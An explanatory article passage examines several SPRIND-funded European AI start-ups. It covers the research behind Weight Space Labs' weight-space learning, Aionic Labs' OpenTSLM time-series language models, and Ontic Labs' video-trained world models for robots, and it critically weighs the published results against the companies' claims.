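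Two approaches in SPRIND's announcement do not clearly belong to any of the five teams whose work is known. One is continual learning with world models that adapt after every interaction, and the other is automating scientific discovery. Either could belong to Continuous Intelligence, Paradigma, After Labs or an unnamed team.

### Continuous Intelligence and continual learning

The name Continuous Intelligence suggests continual learning, but SPRIND has not said that the company works on this. Continual learning means a model keeps learning after deployment without losing what it learned before. Current language models mostly cannot do this. A chatbot can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but the conversation does not change its weights.

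*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains why the problem is difficult. A neural network spreads its knowledge across its weights, so many skills depend on the same weights. Training the network on something new changes weights that older skills need, and those skills can suddenly disappear. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

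A warehouse robot that has learned to handle boxes might become worse at it after training only on bags. Its developers can mix some of the old examples into the new training, but then they have to store and reprocess the old data. The human brain seems to avoid this problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, and the neocortex, which changes more gradually.

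A system like the one SPRIND describes would update its world model while in use. If a robot slipped on a wet floor, it could immediately change its predictions about that floor instead of waiting for the next training run.

Experts disagree about how hard this is. As Transformer reported, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

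Alternatively, labs may not need continual learning. Patel sets out this argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, although his title suggests he expects otherwise. Many employees need about six months to become productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window, the material it can consult at one time, it could use that experience without changing its weights. A European lab that specialised in continual learning would then have solved a problem that its larger competitors did not need to solve.

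Continual learning would also complicate the external testing that Duettmann and Wulfmeier want. A model that changes after every interaction may no longer behave as it did when outsiders tested it, so they would have to keep testing it.

### Paradigma and After Labs

SPRIND has published even less about what Paradigma does. The name means "paradigm" in both Italian and German, so the company could be either the Italian team or the third German one. The name also gives little indication of the technology, since SPRIND says that all ten teams are looking for a new paradigm.

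Equally little is known about After Labs, which could be working on scientific discovery, continual learning or something that SPRIND left out of its summary. The first useful evidence about both companies may come from the technical reports or preprints that SPRIND suggests as Stage 1 results, if the teams publish them.

### The teams that started early

SPRIND describes its earlier Funke, Next Frontier AI Concepts, as a bridge to keep promising teams going until July 2026 so that they would not lose important people.

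SPRIND closed applications on 11 January, four days before the date Mörsch had given, and scheduled online pitches for 22 January. The Funke was to start in early February, with a two-month first stage and a three-month second stage. Each team could receive up to €100,000 a month, less than a quarter of the monthly maximum in Stage 1 of the Challenge. In return, SPRIND expected each team to produce a theoretical foundation, a realistic roadmap and a "sign of life", meaning some evidence that the main idea worked and could scale.

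The second stage had room for five teams, but SPRIND lists only two projects: "The World Model for Molecular Biology" and "Efficient online synthesis of world models". Judging by its title, the biology project aims to predict how molecules or cells will behave. "Online" in machine learning usually means learning from data as it arrives, so the other project probably builds or updates its world models during use.

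SPRIND lists the projects without naming the teams, so it is unclear whether either team entered the Challenge. The online project resembles the continual-learning approach in the July announcement, but the resemblance is not enough to identify it. SPRIND did not mention molecular biology in July, although a project in that field could count as automating scientific discovery. If neither team entered, the Funke kept two research groups going for a few months but did not serve as the bridge SPRIND had intended.

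### The two undisclosed teams

In late November 2026, more than four months after the selection, SPRIND still listed two teams as being in "stealth mode". Start-ups in stealth keep their name or product secret, often to avoid alerting competitors or because they are still negotiating with investors.

This is common among private companies, but these two can receive up to €6 million of public money between them in Stage 1. SPRIND and the jury presumably know who they are, but nobody else can check whether their ideas are new, where they are headquartered or whether they have links to a juror. They may not have to reveal much by February either, since a technical report that only SPRIND and the jury read could apparently meet the Stage 1 milestone.

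## How Weight Space Labs learns from trained networks

Weight Space Labs wants to make language models more efficient by training a model on other networks' weights. It is easier to assess than the teams in stealth mode because researchers at the University of St. Gallen have been publishing on what appears to be the same idea since 2021.

SPRIND has not named the founders. The evidence points to the research group of Damian Borth, a professor of AI and machine learning at St. Gallen. SPRIND counts a St. Gallen spin-out among the ten teams, and "weight space learning" is the group's main subject. SPRIND was also supporting the research before the Challenge began. *GeoSANE* (Hanna, Falk and colleagues, March 2026) acknowledges the agency's funding for a project called Model Foundry. Borth may not be a founder, since former students or colleagues could have started the company. The group's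 papers are the best guide to the company's technology, though it may be using a newer method.

### Weights as training data

A trained network's weights are a long list of numbers, and its architecture determines where each number goes. A language model learns patterns from billions of sentences and can then write new sentences. Borth wants a model to learn from the weights of thousands of networks in the same way, so that it can analyse an unfamiliar network or generate the weights for a new one.

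In The TWIML AI Podcast's *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026), Borth argues that developers are running out of new data, while public repositories are full of trained models that already contain the results of expensive computing. Hugging Face, the repository his group uses, has more than a million models.

The group started with a tiny experiment, training a model on 600 small networks and testing it on 300 others. Using only a network's weights, the model could estimate how accurately that network classified images. In one example Borth gives, the model estimated 90 percent and the true figure was 92. But all the networks had the same architecture and had learned from the same data, which made the task much easier.

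### From a model zoo to a new network

The method starts with a collection of trained networks, called a model zoo. The group used to train its own, but Borth points out that a lab gains very little if it trains 1,000 networks to generate one more. For *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) therefore downloaded 2,000 image-processing models from Hugging Face, with 171 billion weights in total. Almost a third of the models had names that did not indicate their architecture.

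Next, the software writes out the weights of each layer as one row and cuts the row into pieces of equal length, called tokens. In GeoSANE, a token holds 230 weights. The software labels each token with its position in the whole network, its layer number and its position within that layer. The model processes a limited window of tokens at a time, so it can handle networks of very different sizes.

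The model itself is an autoencoder, which has two halves. An encoder compresses the tokens into short codes, and a decoder tries to recover the original weights from those codes. Training adjusts both halves to reduce a combined error:

(1 − γ) × reconstruction error + γ × contrastive error

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and recovered weights. The contrastive error is high if a network and a slightly noisy copy of it get very different codes, or if two different networks get similar ones. The number γ sets the balance between the two. Falk and colleagues also rescale the weights before calculating the reconstruction error, because layers with large weights would otherwise dominate the training.

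To generate a network, the user supplies an existing one as a prompt. The encoder turns it into codes, the software picks random codes close to them, and the decoder converts these into weights. The new network has the same architecture as the prompt and usually needs some fine-tuning on the target task. Hanna and colleagues generated ten candidates for each prompt and fine-tuned the best three.

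### Why the order of neurons matters

Many different lists of numbers can describe the same network. For example, a network might have one input and two neurons. The first neuron multiplies the input by 2, the second multiplies it by 5, and both pass on positive results unchanged. The output is 3 times the first result plus 1 times the second. For an input of 1, that gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11.

The weights of this network are 2, 5, 3, 1. If a programmer swaps the two neurons and moves their connections with them, the list becomes 5, 2, 1, 3, but the output is still 11. A layer with 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and each further layer multiplies that number.

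This makes learning harder because the autoencoder receives very different lists for networks that do exactly the same thing. It also makes blending networks risky. The average of the two lists above is 3.5, 3.5, 2, 2, and a network with those weights outputs 14.

One remedy is to show the autoencoder reordered copies of the same network during training, much as developers of image models use flipped photographs. Another is to reorder every network to match a reference before training starts, as Gupta, Biggs and colleagues did for their generator, DeepWeightFlow. The St. Gallen group has mostly relied on the first method, which encourages the autoencoder to treat equivalent networks alike but does not guarantee that it will.

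### The 350 GPU-hours

Borth says that, on satellite images, his method needed 350 GPU-hours to roughly match a model whose developers reported 12,000. (One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) The resource list on The TWIML AI Podcast's episode page names the two papers as GeoSANE and TerraFM.

*TerraFM* (2025) describes a model with 300 million weights that learned from satellite images in the usual way, on 64 GPUs. GeoSANE learned first from general image models, then from 103 existing satellite-image models with about 38 billion weights in total. Hanna and colleagues report using a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Their paper does not give Borth's figure of 350 hours, which would mean the chip ran for about two weeks.

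The paper compares networks generated by GeoSANE with TerraFM on four classification tests. GeoSANE's networks scored 1.1 and 0.8 points higher on two tests, and TerraFM scored 0.9 and 0.4 points higher on the other two, so Borth's description of their quality is fair.

The comparison of computing is less fair, because the 12,000 hours include learning from raw images, while the 350 hours exclude all the computing used to train the 103 models. Someone who can download those models for free does save the money needed to train them, but only because others have already paid for the training.

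TerraFM also took many more hours to train than some other satellite-image models. *RAMEN* (2025) reports training one from data in about 800 hours on H100s, and *FLORO* (2026) reports 480 hours on V100s, a much older chip. GeoSANE's advantage is 34-fold over TerraFM but little more than twofold over RAMEN. *FLORO* warns that hours from different studies are not directly comparable as a measure of computing. The hours also don't show whether either model is as good as GeoSANE.

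Another experiment in the GeoSANE paper is better evidence that the method works. Its prompts were networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Hanna and colleagues fine-tuned these networks and the generated ones by the same amount. The generated networks did better on all ten datasets, by 3.9 points on average.

On fMoW, a dataset with 63 types of places, a network trained from scratch scored 35.7 percent, the ImageNet network 52.4 and the generated network 58.9, so ordinary pretraining accounted for most of the improvement. When the group left the satellite models out of the autoencoder's training, the generated networks' average advantage over the ImageNet networks fell from 3.9 points to less than 0.1. The new networks had evidently gained something useful from the satellite models' weights. The effect on the EuroSAT dataset is harder to interpret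 because the collection included a model already fine-tuned on it.

### WeightCLIP

GeoSANE needs a good network as a prompt to generate another good one. This requirement limits the method, though it is less of a problem when the prompt comes from a different field, as it did with the satellite images.

*WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) uses data as the prompt instead. The paper came from Borth's group and appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. WeightCLIP is named after CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. It treats the dataset a network learned from as the network's caption, and is trained to give the two similar codes. To generate a new network, the user supplies example images. The software turns them into a dataset code, a small additional model translates this into codes for a network, and the decoder produces the weights.

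The group built one zoo of 10,000 small image networks from 20 datasets and another of 1,000 larger networks, called ResNet-18s, from 10 datasets. It then tested WeightCLIP on six datasets that it had kept out of training. These are the accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-18 on three of them, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Dataset | Starting weights | No training | 1 epoch | 10 epochs |
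|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Random | 33.3 | 60.7 | 81.7 |
| COVID-19 | WeightCLIP | 45.9 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| Speed signs | Random | 25.0 | 26.1 | 48.3 |
| Speed signs | WeightCLIP | 40.0 | 48.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 10.0 | 38.9 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | WeightCLIP | 11.0 | 47.7 | 70.3 |

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the generated network was barely better than guessing until it had some training. Asefaw and colleagues therefore describe their networks as good starting points rather than finished models. On the speed signs, the better start still gave a 26-point advantage after ten epochs.

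The main comparisons are with random weights and earlier methods for finding or generating networks. They do not include a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which many engineers would start with. Since ImageNet pretraining accounted for most of the gain on fMoW, WeightCLIP's practical advantage may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

The paper also tests repairing a generated network by adjusting its compressed code instead of its weights. After 20 small updates, average accuracy across the six datasets rose from 27.7 to 44.9 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning with the same data and number of updates.

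Borth thinks a bank or hospital could also use data prompts to get a network without sharing any records, by sending a single code that summarises its dataset. He acknowledges that researchers would have to check whether an attacker could work out from the code whose records were in the dataset.

### What a tenfold saving would take

SPRIND required every team to promise a tenfold improvement, and for Weight Space Labs one natural measure is the cost of building a language model. If conventional training costs €10 million, the company would have to reach the same quality for €1 million, including any repair training and a share of the cost of the zoo and the autoencoder.

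The group has only begun to work with language models. Falk and colleagues used their autoencoder, which had learned only from image models, to generate weights for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Borth says the generated weights were a useful starting point and made training faster.

In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University, the Korean institute KAIST and Oxford trained 100 GPT-2 models at each of three sizes, on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. Their generator then produced complete models for new mixtures, and these models worked without further training. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed from that of models trained on those mixtures by 4.1 to 5.1 percent on average. Reusing the existing model with the most similar mixture gave a difference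 of 5.8 to 6.0 percent.

This is the best evidence so far that the idea can work for language, but the experiment made the task easier. All 100 models of a given size shared the first 85 percent of their training, so the generator mainly had to reproduce the effects of the last 15 percent. The compression step also used every model, including those the researchers held back for testing. Training a new model from the shared starting point would take only 15 percent of the full computation, so the generator would save computation only after producing more than 100 models.

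The largest of these models has 355 million weights, a thousandth as many as a language model with 355 billion. The largest network in the GeoSANE experiments has about 300 million. Asefaw and colleagues say their method's computing needs grow in proportion to the size of the network, because it works on tokens. A zoo of 100 language models with 70 billion weights each would contain 184 times as many weights as GeoSANE's. If the 350 GPU-hours grew in proportion, training on that zoo would take about 65,000 GPU-hours, which a team with €3 million could probably afford. A larger autoencoder would cost more, and the pieces it generates would still have to work together in a much bigger network.

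Such a zoo would also depend on other companies continuing to publish large models, and the best ones are not public. Borth argues that the computing behind existing models is already paid for, and that combining them can produce a better model than any one of them. GeoSANE provides some support for the second claim. On one land-cover test it scored 54.3, against 49.8 for CROMA, a satellite model whose weights were in GeoSANE's collection, although the two used different architectures. A European lab would need a similar result with language models to overtake the companies whose models it learned from.

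Loss of quality may be the hardest problem. When the group first put reconstructed weights back into a network, their average error was tiny but the network no longer worked. Borth compares such weights to the blurry pictures from early image generators, which had the right overall shapes but lacked detail. His group is experimenting with training objectives that preserve more detail, and he suggests adding a second model to fill it in, as image researchers did. For now, fine-tuning repairs the damage. It ran for 50 epochs in the GeoSANE experiments, though performance usually levelled off earlier. For a large language model, even one pass through the original training data would take about as much compute as conventional training, so fine-tuning would have to work with a small fraction of that data.

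The company could also aim to make language models cheaper to run. Hanna and colleagues generated image networks with 11 million weights and compared them with networks of the same size made by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The generated networks scored higher on all six datasets, by up to 16.4 points. With 3.5 million weights, they scored higher on five datasets but clearly lower on fMoW. If the advantage carried over to language, Weight Space Labs could offer small models that do the work of much larger ones, and customers would save money each time they used them.

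## How Aionic Labs joins language models to time series

Aionic Labs is building language models that can take in measurements from hearts, machines and power grids as well as text. Motherbase's directory lists it as a Zurich company founded in 2026, with an estimated three employees. On its recruitment page, Aionic Labs presents OpenTSLM, a family of models published in October 2025 and accepted at ICML 2026, as its own work.

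The company does not name its founders there, and SPRIND has not named them either. The link to ETH Zurich is clearer, since SPRIND counts an ETH spin-out among the ten teams, and the Agentic Systems Lab's *Time Series Language Models* describes OpenTSLM as the work of that ETH group with researchers from Stanford and Google. Robert Jakob and Kevin O'Sullivan lead the lab, according to Agent Community's *agentic systems lab*. Some of OpenTSLM's researchers presumably founded the company, but it is unclear which.

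### Why numbers make poor text

A time series is a list of measurements in the order a sensor took them. A vibration sensor on a pump might record 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 1.9 and 0.3, and the 1.9 could be the first sign of a worn bearing. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels, called leads, so at 100 readings per second it produces 12,000 numbers in ten seconds.

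Pasting those numbers into a chatbot as text can take up many tokens, the small units in which a language model processes text. In *OpenTSLM* (Langer, Kaar and colleagues, 2025), each ECG written out this way took up about 80,000 tokens, or nearly seven per reading, because the format gave every digit its own token. Fine-tuning a model on a single ECG would have needed more than 100 GB of memory.

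Presentation slides on the ICML website give further reasons. Language models learn by picking the right token from a list, which works poorly for numbers. If the answer is 500, a guess of 499 gets every digit wrong even though it is off by only one. Developers also filter most numerical data out of the training text.

Small models often failed completely in the tests by Langer and colleagues. One model, given a person's motion data and asked what the person was doing, started counting up from 1.

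### Two ways to feed in a signal

OpenTSLM cuts a signal into short patches of, for example, four readings each. A small network turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers the rest of the model can use, and adds information about the patch's position.

Before this step, the software rescales the signal to lie between −1 and 1. Because a resting heart rate and a racing one could then look the same, the software adds the original average, spread and sampling rate to the accompanying text.

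Langer and colleagues designed two ways to use these vectors. OpenTSLM-SoftPrompt converts them into the format of word tokens and inserts them into the prompt between pieces of text. With patches of four readings, an ECG takes up 3,000 tokens instead of 80,000. Light fine-tuning then teaches the language model to use the converted vectors.

OpenTSLM-Flamingo keeps the signal separate from the text, as an earlier model called Flamingo did with images. An extra network compresses each series into a fixed number of vectors, 64 by default, however long the series is. New layers inside the language model look up information in those vectors, while the model's original weights stay frozen. Each new layer calculates:

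x + γ × softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Here x is the model's current representation of the text. The layer computes Q from the text, and K and V from the signal. Multiplying Q by K scores how relevant each signal vector is to each piece of text, and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector being compared, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the vectors in V. The learned number γ sets how strongly the signal affects x, and at γ = 0 the layer leaves x unchanged.

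The two designs need very different amounts of memory. These are the gigabytes needed to train each one with a version of Meta's Llama that has about a billion weights:

| Signal | SoftPrompt | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 series of 100 readings | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| 1 series of 1,000 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| 1 series of 10,000 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| 2 series of 10,000 | 93.3 | 20.4 |
| 5 series of 10,000 | Out of memory | 21.0 |

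SoftPrompt's resource use looks closer to quadratic than exponential in signal length, as expected from a model that compares every token with every other, though Langer and colleagues call the growth exponential. SoftPrompt is the more efficient design for short signals but quickly becomes impractical for long ones.

### Learning to explain an answer

Training starts with multiple-choice questions about simple patterns, such as rising and falling trends, and with captions for charts. The model then learns to recognise a person's activity, identify stages of sleep and answer questions about ECGs. For these harder tasks, it has to write out its reasoning before it answers.

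Few datasets contain written reasoning of this kind, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write it. They gave GPT-4o a plot of each signal, the correct answer and a wrong alternative. They told it to reason as if it did not know the answer and finish with the correct one. OpenTSLM then learned to predict this text token by token.

This is an easy way to get hundreds of thousands of explanations, but GPT-4o wrote them to justify answers it already had. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that it did poorly when interpreting the plots unaided. For sleep and ECGs, they also instructed it never to express uncertainty, so a medical model trained on these explanations could learn to sound certain when it shouldn't.

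The wrong alternatives in the activity data were easy to rule out. For walking upstairs, they included sitting and running but not ordinary walking, so GPT-4o never had to explain the hardest distinction.

### From a heartbeat to a written answer

One published example is a question about what kind of extrasystole (extra heartbeat) a 37-year-old man's ECG shows. The options are two specific kinds, an unspecified kind and none.

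OpenTSLM-Flamingo receives 12 leads with 1,000 readings each. It cuts every lead into patches (250 if each holds four readings) and compresses them into 64 vectors per lead, or 768 for the whole ECG. The language model takes the question and the patient's details as text, and the new layers feed it information from the vectors as it generates a response. The response describes a regular rhythm with a P wave, the small bump before a heartbeat, ahead of each main spike. It reports no early or unusually wide beats and correctly answers "none".

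The explanation is less convincing in another example, which asks whether a 40-year-old woman's P wave has a normal duration. The model's explanation puts the duration within the normal range, but its final answer is "none" instead of "within the normal range". The dataset's label is also "none", so the model got credit for an answer that contradicts its explanation. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that their training method does nothing specific to make the final answer correct.

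The patient details also look suspicious. All four published ECG examples list the same signal problems, extra beats and a pacemaker, including one whose correct answer is that there are no extra beats. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and the software may have filled in the details wrongly.

### Scores and the cardiologists' review

The activity task uses 2.56 seconds of motion data and has eight possible answers. The sleep task uses 30 seconds of brain activity and has five. The ECG task has 3,138 different questions, built from 42 templates. The table shows the best F1 score of each type of model, out of 100. F1 is high when a model finds most cases of a category with few false alarms. This version averages over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

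| Task | OpenTSLM | Fine-tuned on numbers as text | Fine-tuned on plots | GPT-4o with numbers as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 65.4 | 60.4 | 44.0 | 3.0 |
| Sleep | 69.9 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| ECG | 40.3 | Out of memory | 26.2 | 18.2 |

SoftPrompt achieved the best sleep score and Flamingo the best ECG score. Flamingo's sleep score rose from 51.4 to 68.3 when the researchers replaced their own signal encoder with Chronos-2, a model Amazon had already trained on time series.

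Treating signals separately seems to matter most when they are long. A model fine-tuned on plain digits came within five points of OpenTSLM on the activity task, which has only 128 readings per channel, but the same approach failed on the sleep task, which has 3,000 readings.

The sleep result may be somewhat inflated. The share of each sleep stage is almost identical in the training and test data, which suggests that the researchers split the data by 30-second segment rather than by person. If so, the model could have trained on segments from the same nights it was tested on, and its score for a new patient would probably be lower.

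Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of the ECG explanations, with at least two assessing each. They judged 92.9 percent of the interpretations correct or partly correct. Their more detailed ratings were lower, with 65.5 percent positive about whether the model had identified the relevant features, 62.5 percent about its reasoning, and 85.1 percent about its use of the patient's background. However, the background information supplied to the model looks unreliable in the published examples.

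The same model answered only 46 percent of the test questions correctly. So some of the explanations the cardiologists approved of probably led to wrong answers, although the review sampled the question types more evenly than the test did. The cardiologists also had no explanations from other models or from doctors for comparison.

### What the baselines leave out

The only large model in the comparison was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had no training on these tasks and could not run code. rjakob announced *OpenTSLM* on Hacker News and described the activity result as about six times the accuracy with a model 200 times smaller, or "~1,000× efficiency". But GPT-4o scored 10.8 when given plots, and the small model fine-tuned on digits scored 60.4, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the sixfold gain. A number like this would not be good evidence for the tenfold improvement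 that SPRIND required teams to promise.

Several commenters asked why a normal language model should not just call a signal-analysis program and interpret the result. That would often be cheaper, and programs for reading ECGs already exist. Langer and colleagues did not compare OpenTSLM with this approach.

A later paper from the same group, *TS-Haystack* (Zumarraga, Kaar and colleagues, 2026), used ten tasks based on recordings of up to 24 hours, such as finding when an event happened or counting how often it did. The researchers trained their own model, OpenTSLM-Flamingo, and three similar models on these tasks and compared them with a system built around GPT-5.4, and OpenTSLM-Flamingo did badly.

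In that system, a specialised classifier writes a timeline of what it detects in the recording. GPT-5.4 reads the timeline and can have the classifier recheck particular segments, but never receives the signal. The system matched or beat the time-series language models on nine of the ten tasks. It located an activity in two hours of wrist-sensor data 55 percent of the time, while OpenTSLM-Flamingo almost never did.

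Zumarraga and colleagues suspect that the cause is the fixed number of vectors, which also keeps Flamingo's memory use constant. At 100 readings per second, two hours of data fill 180,000 patches, which the model compresses about 2,800-fold into 64 vectors. Each vector covers almost two minutes on average, so an irregular heartbeat lasting a second or two can easily disappear.

The tool-using system is not a general solution either. It needed a separate classifier for each type of signal, and its average accuracy on nine-hour sleep recordings fell to 24 percent, slightly below OpenTSLM's 27 percent. When GPT-5.4 received a correct timeline instead, it answered 93 to 97 percent of questions correctly. The language model could evidently do the reasoning, and the hard part was extracting the right events from the signal.

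That leaves room for a company that reads signals very well. But OpenTSLM contained a language model with only a billion weights in this test, so the result does not show how its encoder would do with a much stronger language model. Zumarraga and colleagues also did not give GPT-5.4 the raw data and let it write its own analysis code, an approach many engineers would try first in 2026.

### Factories, energy and medicine

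Aionic Labs promises models for personalised medicine, factories, energy systems and the "autonomous enterprise", but the OpenTSLM paper covers only signals from the human body. Its medical results are promising for research but far from sufficient for clinical use, especially without tests on patients from other hospitals.

The closest evidence on energy comes from *TS-Haystack*, which includes electricity readings from five British homes, though recognising a kettle in a household's electricity use is very different from running a grid. OpenTSLM-Flamingo averaged 38 percent on recordings of up to two hours, while ChatTime, a competing time-series language model, averaged 52 percent before running out of memory on longer recordings.

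There is no comparable evidence for factories, because Zumarraga and colleagues leave industrial sensors to future work. The Agentic Systems Lab lists industrial applications among its projects but reports no results for them. Factory and grid operators would also want forecasts, such as when a bearing will fail or how much power a city will use tomorrow, but neither paper tests forecasting.

According to SPRIND, the time-series work in the Challenge is on AI that works directly with live streams of measurements. OpenTSLM instead answers questions about finished recordings. A hospital could rerun it every ten seconds, but the model would then need some way to retain information from an hour ago.

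SPRIND also ruled out derivatives of established models such as Llama, and OpenTSLM extends Llama and Google's Gemma. Presumably, either the jury treated time series as a new modality, which the rules allow, or Aionic Labs proposed something beyond OpenTSLM. It could, for example, train a model on text and signals together from the start. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a small model trained this way, with 324 million weights, and argues that adapted language models are limited because they first learned without any time series. Training its own model would also make a European lab less dependent on Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose models were used in the OpenTSLM research.

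The range of uses a lab could serve with this approach depends on whether its models' skill with one type of signal carries over to others. A model trained on data from hearts, turbines and power grids that could then interpret signals from an unfamiliar machine with little extra training would be a foundation model in the full sense. It could serve many industries, even if it never matched the leading chatbots at writing or programming. According to a commenter who quoted it under rjakob's post, the first version of the OpenTSLM paper acknowledged that its models had not yet been shown to generalise to unseen data.

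If each type of signal keeps needing its own training, Aionic Labs would look more like a supplier of specialised tools for other companies' language models to use. That could be a good business, but the company would not meet SPRIND's definition of a frontier lab. The business would also be easier to copy, because the MIT licence lets any competitor use the OpenTSLM code commercially. Aionic Labs would need data or methods that others lack, and SPRIND expects teams to have such "technical secrets" by October 2027.

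## How Ontic Labs and UMA approach robots and the physical world

Ontic Labs in Tübingen and UMA in Paris both work on physical AI, which means AI for robots and other machines that act in the real world. Ontic Labs wants to build a single world model, a model of how the physical world behaves, that any robot can use. UMA's plan also involves a world model, but the company is building the robots too, including their hands, and wants them to learn new tasks on the job.

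### Predicting what happens to a cup

A robot can use a world model to predict how its actions will affect its surroundings. According to *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), such a model typically has three parts. An encoder compresses camera images into a compact description of the scene, a dynamics model predicts how that description will change, and a decoder turns the prediction back into images if someone needs them.

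Suppose a robot has to push a full cup 10 cm across a table, towards an edge 30 cm away. Its software proposes three pushes, and the world model predicts the result of each. The software then scores each push by how many centimetres it misses the target, and adds 100 if the cup spills:

| Push | Predicted movement | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, near the base | 9 cm | Cup stays upright | 1 |
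| Fast, near the base | 34 cm | Cup falls off the table | 124 |
| Slow, near the rim | 2 cm | Cup tips over | 108 |

The robot chooses the slow push near the base because that push has the lowest score. It makes only the first part of the push, then takes new images and repeats the calculation, since the real cup may be heavier than the model predicted.

A robot can also practice in a world model. Its control program can make millions of attempts there without breaking a cup, before the robot tries the task on a real table.

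Both uses depend on accurate predictions. Each prediction builds on the previous one, so an error of 1 mm per step in the same direction grows to 2 cm after 20 steps. *Physical AI* (2026) also warns that a control program may exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that cups never tip over, the program could rate a hard push at the rim as a good plan.

The right data is also hard to get. The Princeton IROM Lab says that robot data, which includes actions, is scarce, and that the abundant video on the internet lacks them. For example, a video of someone pushing a cup shows the cup moving, but not the commands that would make a robot do the same.

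One solution is to train a model mostly on video and add a little robot data at the end. Meta did this with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then 62 hours of robot video. According to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Can world models unlock general purpose robotics*, robot arms using it picked up and placed objects successfully 80 percent of the time, in different laboratories and without training on that task.

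### Ontic Labs and its model of physical dynamics

Ontic Labs has a similar plan. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Wieland Brendel co-founds Ontic Labs securing 3M SPRIND funding for physical AI* (2026), the company is building world models that learn physics from large-scale video. It hopes robot makers will then no longer have to program a robot for every task. Its founders, Omid Taheri, Mikel Zhobro, Wieland Brendel, Georg Martius and Gerard Pons-Moll, come from the University of Tübingen and the city's Max Planck and ELLIS institutes.

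Martius, a professor at the University of Tübingen, told the university (2026) that the model would learn from "videos and experiences" and that the company wanted to use it to train robots. By "experiences" he presumably meant recordings of robots or people acting on objects, a second source of data that would supply the information about actions that ordinary video lacks.

Brendel says of today's models, "What's missing isn't scale — it's understanding." That fits SPRIND's rule against making scale the main idea. But a model that learns from large-scale video still depends partly on scale, and the company needs first signs of a scaling dimension by February.

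None of these announcements describes a working model. The founders' earlier academic papers give the best idea of how one might work, although the company may be using a different method.

The most relevant paper is by Zhobro, Geist and Martius (2025), in *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos*. They thank Taheri and Brendel for advice, so four of the five founders had some connection to the work. Their model, 3DGSim, turns images from four cameras into a cloud of 3D particles. Each particle has a position and a list of other numbers, which can represent its appearance and physical properties such as friction. A transformer then predicts how each particle will move:

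new position = old position + predicted change

3DGSim updates some of the other numbers in the same way. To check the prediction, it draws the particles as soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and compares the picture with the actual next frame. It learns only from the differences between the two, so nobody has to specify an object's weight or material.

During training, 3DGSim predicts 12 frames in a row, basing later predictions on earlier ones, which teaches it to cope with accumulating errors. When the researchers trained it to predict only two, its score on elastic objects fell from 33.15 to 26.43.

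These scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios, which measure how closely the predicted images match the correct ones. An increase of 10 means that the squared error is ten times smaller. The table compares 3DGSim with Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia that the researchers fine-tuned on their data:

| Objects | 3DGSim | Fine-tuned Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 33.15 | 26.97 |
| Cloth | 26.46 | 23.12 |
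| Rigid | 28.35 | 27.31 |

3DGSim's error was about 75% smaller than Cosmos's on elastic objects, but only about 20% smaller on rigid ones. 3DGSim had the advantage of images from four cameras, while Cosmos had images from only one.

Zhobro and colleagues also tested altered scenes. When they removed the ground, 3DGSim predicted that the object would keep falling, while Cosmos left it floating where the ground had been. 3DGSim also gave plausible predictions for several objects colliding, although it had trained only on single objects. It needed less than six minutes of video for each elastic object and about six days of training on one H100 chip.

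All these objects were simulated, and they fell with no robot pushing them. The researchers also ran a small test with 64 real recordings of people handling objects, using hand positions as the actions. The model could predict up to eight seconds of movement, including one hand passing an object to the other, but the paper calls these results preliminary and includes a failure.

Ontic Labs would have to close a large gap between this research and its plan. Training 3DGSim failed with two views from a set of four cameras, and most online video comes from a single camera. Zhobro and colleagues expect that newer methods for reconstructing a scene from one camera will help.

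Speed could be another problem. On an H100, 3DGSim predicts about 16 frames per second. A robot comparing 100 possible pushes, each lasting one second at 12 frames per second, would need about 75 seconds unless it ran the predictions in parallel.

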